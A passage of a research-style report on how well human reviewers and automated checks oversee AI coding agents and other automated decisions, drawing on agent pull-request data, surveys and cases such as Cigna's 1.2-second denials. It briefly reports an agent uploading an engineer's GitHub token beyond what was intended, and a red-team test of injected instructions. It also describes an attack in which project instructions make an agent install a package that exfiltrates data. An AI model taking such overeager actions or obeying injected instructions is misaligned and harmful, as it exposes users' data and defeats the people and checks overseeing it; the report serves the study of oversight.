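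More recent figures don't settle whether it has. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of coding agents' activity on GitHub, found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and early June 2026, and for 54.5% of 268 from July and August. A ten-point difference would rarely arise by chance between simple random samples of this size, but the index appears to take up to 120 pull requests from each agent, so a little-used agent can count as much as a popular one. The later sample also added an agent, ZCode, with a human review rate of 13.3%. The rate rose from 33.3% to 44.4% for Claude Code and fell from 87.5% to 70.7% for Cursor. The overall increase in unreviewed pull requests may therefore reflect a different mix of agents, and Amplifying labels the index a preview.

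### What the records can show about firms

Most public repositories are a poor guide to what firms do, because a volunteer who maintains a small project alone has no colleague to review the code and no auditor to satisfy. The evidence from the two companies and the AI organizations' public code is more relevant, but mixed. Human review coverage fell at the software company that was trying to double its output. It stayed level in the AI organizations' repositories, apart from the high-volume accounts. It rose to 100% at the fintech startup because the firm wanted evidence for an audit.

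Firms therefore don't inevitably drop code review as AI writes more of their code. Targets and audits seem to matter a lot, although three cases are too few to separate their effects from the organizations' other differences. The software company is probably not unique, since Faros also found more unreviewed merges when teams used more AI. But the company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target for merged code, so other firms may well have cut human review by less.

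Stronger evidence, from both the software company and the AI organizations' repositories, shows that reviewers comment less per unit of code. In those repositories, reviewed pull requests with detectable AI use received 36% as many human comments per changed line in June 2026 as reviewed pull requests did in early 2024. Wordier code may explain some of this decline.

A firm could learn more from its own records than outsiders can from public ones, because it knows which accounts its agents can use, who asked for each change and which repositories its customers depend on. A report that a person approved every change means little unless the firm can rule out approvals that agents submitted in people's names.

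## Tests of whether human reviewers catch errors

Firms can test whether reviewers notice serious faults by planting errors in the work they review. Approval records can't show this, even when the firm is sure that a person gave the approval. Anthropic published one such test in August 2026, when it announced Claude Code's new default.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

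The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from those numbers:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
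| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have added very little as a backup for the automated check. They refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. Letting either the testers or the check block a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* caught everything at first, and its rate never fell below 20%, which is higher than the testers' rate even early in a session.

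Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the vendor randomized the command's position in the sequence of prompts. If it didn't, careless testers could be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts.

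With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but whether the figure applies to ordinary work is much less certain. The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer whose own database is at risk has a good reason to read the command and may know the project well enough to see that it doesn't belong. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, and real dangers are often less obvious than these were. Developers working on their own projects probably catch more than 13.6%, but the experiment can't show how much more.

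Anthropic's announcement also doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in the study. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Overblocking is unlikely to explain the check's score, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of real traffic, according to earlier Anthropic figures quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. It missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which an agent does more than the user intended. In one such case at Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster.

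People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to spot them. On average, they caught 66% of the threats. Some succeeded by refusing almost everything. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

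The game and the experiment used different people and different commands, so the 66% and 13.6% figures can't be compared precisely. Still, the gap suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognized a dangerous command if they had been looking for one.

The experiment also covers only permission prompts. People reviewing plans or pull requests have more context and often more time, so the 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how many faults they would find.

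### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions, in which users did have something to lose. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 meant a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

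Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. That could happen if the pipeline flags dangerous attempts that the automated check then blocks. The bias could also run the other way, and Anthropic doesn't describe the flagging rules in enough detail to tell.

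Users also chose their own mode at that time. A programmer working directly on a production database has more reason to keep manual approval, and more opportunity to do serious damage, than one building a prototype. The manual sessions could contain more harm because the work was riskier. Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for this, and it gives neither the number of sessions nor any measure of how well the model's grades matched human ones.

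The comparison is reasonable evidence that seriously harmful actions get past manual approval in real work, though existing allow rules may have let some through without a prompt. It does little to show that auto mode cuts the risk by more than half.

### Growing approval of agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents in public repositories during 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled, then compared the earliest group with the latest.

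| | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review (first and second half of each reviewer's history) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval rates look low because more than half of the reviews contained only comments. Among reviews that either approved the change or asked for a new version, the share of approvals rose from about 71% to about 88%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change.

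The longer response time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't mean reviewers read more carefully. The researchers think habituation under a growing workload most likely explains the whole pattern, with reviewers waiting longer to start and then looking less closely.

The rival explanation is that the code got better. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more and criticize less when the code is better. The researchers tried several ways to separate the two explanations, but none was decisive.

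In the same repositories, the approval rate for agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. It is therefore unlikely that reviewers became more lenient about everything. But the comparison can't show whether they became more lenient toward agents or the agents' code improved, because either would produce the same divergence.

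A more relevant test was whether approval rose with a reviewer's experience or with the calendar date. If the agents were improving, approval should rise over time even among reviewers with little experience. The researchers fitted a separate model to each reviewer, and 65% of reviewers became more approving with experience, while only 46% did so with time. This favors habituation, but each person's experience and the date necessarily increase together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

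The researchers also found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments. They took this as a sign of declining effort, but better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

Results for individual agents are also inconclusive. Approval rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot, but the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance. Habituation should raise approval for all four, though the samples for Codex and Cursor were small. Among people who reviewed work from more than one agent, approval rose by about nine points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which fits habituation better.

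The study has no direct measure of code quality, as its authors acknowledge. Anthropic's experiment doesn't have this problem, because a clearly dangerous command is just as dangerous after 50 prompts as after five, yet testers stopped fewer of them later on. That result makes it more plausible that code reviewers become somewhat habituated too, but reading a pull request is a different task, and a decline within one session may not resemble a change over several months.

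### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested automation bias by giving doctors advice with known errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

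Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice was wrong in three of the six cases. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the errors lowered scores in the other three cases by an average of about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to *When AI steers clinicians wrong* in NEJM Clinician.

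The trial compared bad advice with good and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI support greatly improved the professionals' decisions, while incorrect support lowered their accuracy to well below its level without AI. The review also reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

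Experience somewhat protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

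These experiments probably overstate how often automation bias causes harm, because they contain far more errors than most products would. But they may understate the share of errors that people miss, since reviewers who regularly see mistakes have more reason to stay alert.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake of trusting AI too little. In the study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, the AI outperformed two-thirds of the participants, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. According to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the radiologists often overrode the AI when it was confident. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical would presumably make this worse. They need to know when to trust the system, which is much harder to teach than skepticism.

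*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign that doctors copied the AI. Notes by physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment were barely distinguishable from notes by physicians who hadn't. This is some reassurance about ordinary practice, but the analysis didn't test whether doctors caught wrong assessments, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

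#### Judgment calls without a right answer

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts form their own view when there is no error to catch. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to estimate the effect of an advisory program for farms, and to recommend expanding or ending the program. Four steps in the analysis, such as choosing a measure of productivity, had two defensible options each. For each step, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The researchers instructed the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

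The analysts chose the agent's option, which a coin flip had determined, 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched it about half the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent's randomly assigned position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. But in an exploratory analysis, its positions on the four earlier steps predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is unlikely to explain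 an effect as large as 86% against 50%.

The 86% isn't a failure rate, because following a reasonable suggestion isn't a mistake. But it is a problem for any firm that treats an expert's approval as a second opinion, because the expert may be repeating the suggestion. Asking the expert may not reveal this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older experiment in which a manipulated listing price shifted estate agents' valuations as much as it shifted students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it.

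### How automation wears down its supervisors

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* was about industrial process control and aircraft, but its argument applies to any job in which a machine does the routine work and a person steps in when it fails. The machine usually fails when something unusual is happening, so the person needs more skill than the routine work required. But the person has lost most of the practice that builds skill, because the machine now does the routine work. The person also has to take over without an up-to-date picture of the situation after hours of watching a system that needed no help.

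Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system often used to do the job by hand, so they bring skills that their successors may never acquire. A firm that tests its reviewers in the first year of automation may therefore see a higher catch rate than it will ten years later. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies the same argument to designers who use AI tools.

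Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening with AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its tests, and developers felt so distant from an agent's code that they struggled to fix simple problems. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of finding it hard to pay attention.

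This evidence shows inattention more clearly than lost skill. A developer who trusts passing tests may still know how to find the fault, and reduced brain activity while writing an essay doesn't show that the writer will be less able a year later. Stronger evidence of lost skill would come from testing the same supervisors with seeded errors before and after a long period of working with agents. The two problems also need different remedies, because a break may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who has forgotten how to do the work.

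The claim that skill matters to review has better support. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing the same data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, though they finished less of the test. If reviewers lose this expertise or never gain it, they will probably catch fewer errors.

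Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve anything that sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have measured it.

### Whether to replace review or repair it

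Because human reviewers miss many errors, Anthropic and OpenAI favor automated checks for most of an agent's actions, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign review to account for the limits of human attention.

Besides the 13.6%, the case for replacement rests on how users react to frequent prompts. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these prompts make people less safe by annoying them into giving the agent full access. Without an automated check, those users would have no check. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

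In medicine, adding a person to a capable AI doesn't always help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases resemble the task of approving a recommendation on a screen, though they leave out much of a doctor's work, such as getting the relevant facts from a patient.

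The most serious objection to replacing human approval with automated checks is that a flaw in a widely used check affects all its users at once, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work, but he describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A project's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a particular package before running the tests. Each command looks like ordinary work, but the package secretly sends the user's data elsewhere.

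Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the commands that its automated check missed, so a person would probably approve those commands too. The check's misses are therefore a weak argument for bringing back approval prompts. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could cause harm.

Automated checks also vary. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no check, so nearly all of Anthropic's result comes from the models' own resistance. A firm that hands its approvals to an automated check can't assume it will perform like the one in the 1,053-person experiment.

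Automation may also increase the number of actions agents take. At the experiment's catch rates, manual review would miss about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the automated check would miss 11. If unattended agents did eight times as much work with the same proportion of dangerous commands, the automated check would miss 88, about as many as manual review did before, even though the risk per task would be much lower.

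The case for repairing human review starts from the poor conditions in which people do it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents give overseers too much material and little help in understanding it, so poor results are to be expected. Wauters's players, who knew what to look for, did far better than Anthropic's testers. Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

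However, repaired review might not outperform a good automated check. Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of measures, some of them new, but their paper doesn't test the combination. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of relevant training and still followed bad advice. Very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Even the game's players, who were expecting threats, missed a third of them. Automated checks are also improving. After Anthropic strengthened its check against synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

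The case for repairing human review is stronger where the decision depends on what somebody values. An automated check can recognize that a command deletes a database, but it has no comparable way to decide whether a farm program is worth its cost or which of two reasonable measures an analyst should prefer. People who leave those questions to the AI hand over the decision itself, and the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues suggests that they may not notice.

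The evidence supports replacing routine human approval of permission prompts, at least with a check as good as the one Anthropic tested. It is much less clear what to do about rare, high-stakes actions. Anthropic advises keeping human review for these, which assumes that people will be far more careful than its testers were. That is plausible when prompts are few and a mistake would be serious, but the experiment didn't test those conditions.

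## Surveys and company disclosures from other industries

Most industries outside software have nothing like pull request records or logs of permission prompts, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys of managers and figures that companies publish about themselves. At best, these sources show whether firms say they are keeping people in a workflow and, for a few companies, how much work goes ahead without a person involved. They don't show how well people check the work.

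### Managers' answers about human approval

In August 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked whether organizations let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents either allowed this for certain changes or were building toward it within a year. In July the figure was 75%.

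The 56% includes 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were working toward it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42%.

Each VentureBeat survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members, so the results don't track the same firms over time. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations with autonomous agents. More of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI, but the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Plumb therefore sees a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations.

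Other answers make that doubtful. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys, and companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so a different sort of company probably answered in August. The share of respondents who expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment also barely changed, from 31% to 30%, which is odd if twice as many had just decided to keep it.

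The August survey does give a reason for caution, since 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI before release reported at least one agent or feature that had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

In February and March 2026, KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI governance, surveyed 237 leaders of US organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 63% required human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier (KPMG, *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable*, 2026).

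Many of these firms may not have had agents before. The share of organizations deploying them rose from 12% in 2024 to 54% in early 2026, and a company without agents has no agent outputs to validate. KPMG would have to follow the same companies over time to find out whether firms drop validation as they gain experience.

The wording of the answers matters too. KPMG (2025) reported these changes over a single quarter:

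| Answer about managing the risks of AI agents | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet comfortable with autonomous agents; will require human oversight | 45% | 61% |
| No access to sensitive data without human oversight | 45% | 63% |
| A person validates outputs but does not oversee each action or decision | 25% | 42% |
| Looking to deploy agents from trusted technology providers | 55% | 74% |

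All four answers rose by 16 to 19 percentage points, including the one about technology providers, which is unrelated to human review. Firms may have become more careful about everything, but a different mix of respondents, or people ticking more boxes, would produce the same pattern. In the fourth quarter, when KPMG surveyed 130 people, the answers on sensitive data and trusted providers were roughly level, at 60% and 72%.

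A company that used to approve every step and now checks only the result could also choose the answer about validating outputs. It would add to the increase, even though its staff supervise the agent less closely than before.

A KPMG finding reported in October 2026 put the share of technology firms barring autonomous decisions in high-risk uses at 67%, up from 22%. But KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) had already put the share at roughly two-thirds, so either nearly all the rise happened before then, or the share fell sharply and recovered within months. KPMG's technology surveys have 100 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference between the early 2026 figure and 67% could easily be chance.

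Across all industries, the share rose modestly, from 43% in an earlier KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive to 49% in KPMG's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Each company decides what counts as high-risk, so one that bars a single rare use counts the same as one that bars fifty. The technology survey listed the answer under plans for managing agent risk over the next six to 12 months, so some of these bans may not have been in force yet.

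EY (2026), another consulting firm that sells governance services, surveyed senior AI executives and reported in September that processes and controls were not keeping pace with the rapid deployment of autonomous systems. This is compatible with KPMG's more positive results, because a company can write more rules while its agents take over more of the work.

*The state of AI in 2026*, the latest edition of the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

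McKinsey also asked about human validation in its 2025 edition, and the companies that gained most from AI were more likely to have defined when a person must validate a model's output. Well-run companies may be better both at setting such rules and at profiting from AI, so this doesn't show that validation made AI profitable. The rules also determine which outputs can go unchecked, so these companies could be reviewing a smaller share of their outputs than the rest.

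### What code reviewers say about their own work

Executives may not know how staff carry out a review policy. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on reviewers' own accounts. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. The anonymous survey ran from July 29 to August 21, 2026, and produced 2,590 usable responses.

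The median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. This is one of the few estimates of reviewers' active time, but it relies on respondents' memory. The response rate was 9%, and people who find review burdensome may have been more likely to respond.

Of the 322 developers who answered questions about what had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now put more effort into verifying that a code change addressed the right problem. Half said review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, and 28% disagreed.

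The shift toward design is an improvement if automated tools catch the smaller faults, as some interviewees trusted them to. But interviewees also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and reviewers who stopped reading individual lines because there were too many might also say they now focus on design. Respondents took the survey only once and had to recall how things used to be, so their answers can't show whether reviewers chose to change their role or gave up on reading every line.

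Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than developers who didn't. The tools may still help, since the most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to adopt them.

A few companies openly reject human code review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, the Debian software project and OWASP, a software security organization, require human review of every pull request. StrongDM's rule is unusually useful evidence because it describes current practice and makes the company's intention clear.

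### Loans that Upstart approves without its staff

Upstart, whose lending software serves more than 100 US banks and credit unions, puts its share of fully automated loans at more than 90% (Upstart, 2026). The share was around 70% when the company went public in December 2020, and it passed 90% in 2024. Upstart has added car and home loans since 2020, so the early and recent figures cover different mixes of products.

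The company divides the number of loans that required no human involvement on its part by the total number of loans made, so staff at a partner bank could examine every loan without changing the figure. For personal loans, the measure covers the process from the first rate request to final funding. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, it stops at approval, because some local rules and outside parties require a person to act before funding.

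The measure also leaves out everyone who asked for a rate but never got a loan. Only 19.4% of rate inquiries in 2025 ended in a loan. If applicants who have to send documents to a person are more likely to give up, the measure overstates how much of the process is automated.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants go through automatically and 20 need a manual check. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second take out loans, 40 of the 44 loans will be automated. The reported rate would be 91%, although staff handled a fifth of the applications.

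Upstart's accounts suggest that automation has helped it grow cheaply. The number of loans rose by 115% in 2025, while spending on customer operations rose by 19%, from $158 million to $188 million. Spending per loan therefore fell from about $227 to $126. Removing human checks alone probably saved less than this, because customer operations presumably include much more than checking applications, and the average loan also became smaller.

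The remaining manual work is shrinking as well. In Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Paul Gu, then its chief technology officer, said the company had launched AI voice models for cases that needed a manual verification call. It had also begun to automate document checks at car dealerships and had tripled the share of home equity lines with automated underwriting. If Upstart counts a call by a voice model as automated, its headline automation rate will rise even though the borrower still has to take a call.

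More automation has not obviously led to bad lending. Upstart told investors that its last 12 quarterly groups of loans had returned an average of 6.08 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, and that every group had returned at least 2.7 points more. However, high interest rates can offset many defaults, and investment returns don't measure how many creditworthy people the software wrongly rejected.

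Upstart also doesn't bear all the losses when a loan isn't repaid. Third parties funded 92% of its car loans in the last quarter of 2025, which weakens its incentive to pay for review. It still has some reason to be careful, because investors would stop buying loans that performed badly.

### Insurance claims and the 1.2-second review

Lemonade, a US insurer that sells mainly through an app, reported in its 2020 stock market prospectus that its software paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention. By 2025 the company put the share at around 55%. A claim for a stolen bicycle counts the same as one for a burned-down house in these figures, so the share of money paid out without human review is likely to be much smaller.

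When an insurer's software wrongly pays a claim, the insurer loses the money and has a strong reason to find the mistake, but when it wrongly denies one, the customer bears the loss and may not appeal. After public criticism in 2021, Lemonade said it did not let AI automatically reject claims.

Requiring a doctor to sign off on insurance denials doesn't help much if the doctor doesn't read the claims. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The system flagged claims when the test or procedure did not match the patient's diagnosis on Cigna's list. A company doctor then signed off on the denials, often in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

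At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent six minutes on each claim, the work would have taken 30,000 hours, or more than 90 doctors working full time for the two months. The saving was large, but the checkpoint existed in name only, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple code-matching technology that did not use AI and applied to routine, low-cost tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Those points matter for judging the harm, although a patient may still receive a bill. They don't explain what the doctor's signature added. If matching the codes was enough to decide a claim correctly, Cigna could have defended the system without a doctor. Otherwise, the doctor needed to read the file.

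Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that the company had promised them that doctors would make decisions but had left those decisions to an algorithm. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge assessed whether the allegations were legally sufficient, not whether they were true.

The denials alone don't show how often PxDx was wrong. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal one type of denial. At that rate, an insurer that relies mainly on appeals to find its mistakes will miss most of them.

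### Robotaxis and the staff who remain

Robotaxi companies have publicly removed a human checkpoint, the safety driver. During testing, this person sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Waymo still has staff who help its cars remotely. When a car can't interpret a blocked lane, for example, it can send images to a worker for advice. Waymo says these workers give advice and do not steer. In early 2026, it told a US senator that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. Putting a safety driver in every car on the road would take far more people, even though not all of the fleet is in service at once.

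The remote worker also does a different job from the safety driver, who monitors the car continuously and can brake even when the software detects no problem. A remote worker usually becomes involved only when the car requests help, so the company has replaced live monitoring with escalation. This saves a great deal of labor, but escalation tends to miss mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

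How many staff remain depends on whom a company counts. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise said it needed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Both staffing figures could be right, because the Times figure also covered other operations staff.

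### Firms that put people back

Cruise later reversed its decision to remove safety drivers. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The software had misclassified the collision, which shows the weakness of relying on a car to detect when it needs human help. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the crash, and Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide. It resumed testing on public roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

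In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human, though the AI assistant kept handling most conversations.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 planned job cuts in August 2025. It had linked the cuts to a new voice bot, but the staff union said that calls were increasing and that managers had to help answer them. The bank admitted that it had not assessed the roles adequately.

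Klarna and the bank brought back people to do the work or take over from the AI, not to approve each of its answers, so these cases are weak evidence that firms restore approval gates. They are also a biased sample, because a company that restores review after a minor failure has no reason to announce it, and a company that never regrets removing review doesn't make the news.

### Experience, cost and permission

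A firm that removed checkpoints because of good experience would measure the system's error rate under human review and then relax the review. Robotaxi companies come closest to doing this, since they drove millions of miles with safety drivers before removing them. Upstart also has more than 100 million records of borrowers' repayments, which give it a good basis for testing its lending models. But its automation rate doesn't measure how many errors its staff used to catch, so outsiders can't tell whether experience justified reducing human review. Cruise's crash also shows that long supervised testing can miss a rare and serious failure.

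Cost pressure explains the speed of Cigna's reviews better than experience with slower ones does. ProPublica's documents showed how quickly doctors could deny claims, and Cigna has published nothing to show that slower reviews had stopped finding errors. Klarna's chief executive said the company went too far because of cost. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, review also declined while managers pressed for more output. These cases became public because something looked wrong, so they may overstate how often firms put cost ahead of evidence.

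How far a firm can go in removing human checks depends mainly on what regulators permit. California requires robotaxi companies to get separate permits to test with a driver, test without one and carry the public. Cruise brought back its safety drivers after the state withdrew permission. For car and home loans, Upstart measures automation only up to approval, partly because local rules require a person later in the process. In KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), the most common trigger for overriding an AI output was a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements, named by about half of respondents.

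Firms that are allowed to remove people rarely have reason to do so if those people cost little. Cost seems to be the motive in most of these cases, while experience and regulation affect when the firm acts and where it stops. The surveys can't settle the matter, because they covered which controls managers had or planned, not why they had dropped one. Cigna's case also suggests that a rule requiring a person's approval may only change how a firm saves money, since the firm can keep the doctor but allow only 1.2 seconds for a review.

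## Laws that require human review

Few AI laws require a person to approve every decision. California requires this when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Most other laws let a firm automate a decision if somebody can intervene, or if the person affected can ask for a human review afterwards. None of the laws discussed here sets a minimum review time, so whether a 1.2-second sign-off like those at Cigna counts as review depends on how regulators and courts interpret words such as "meaningful".

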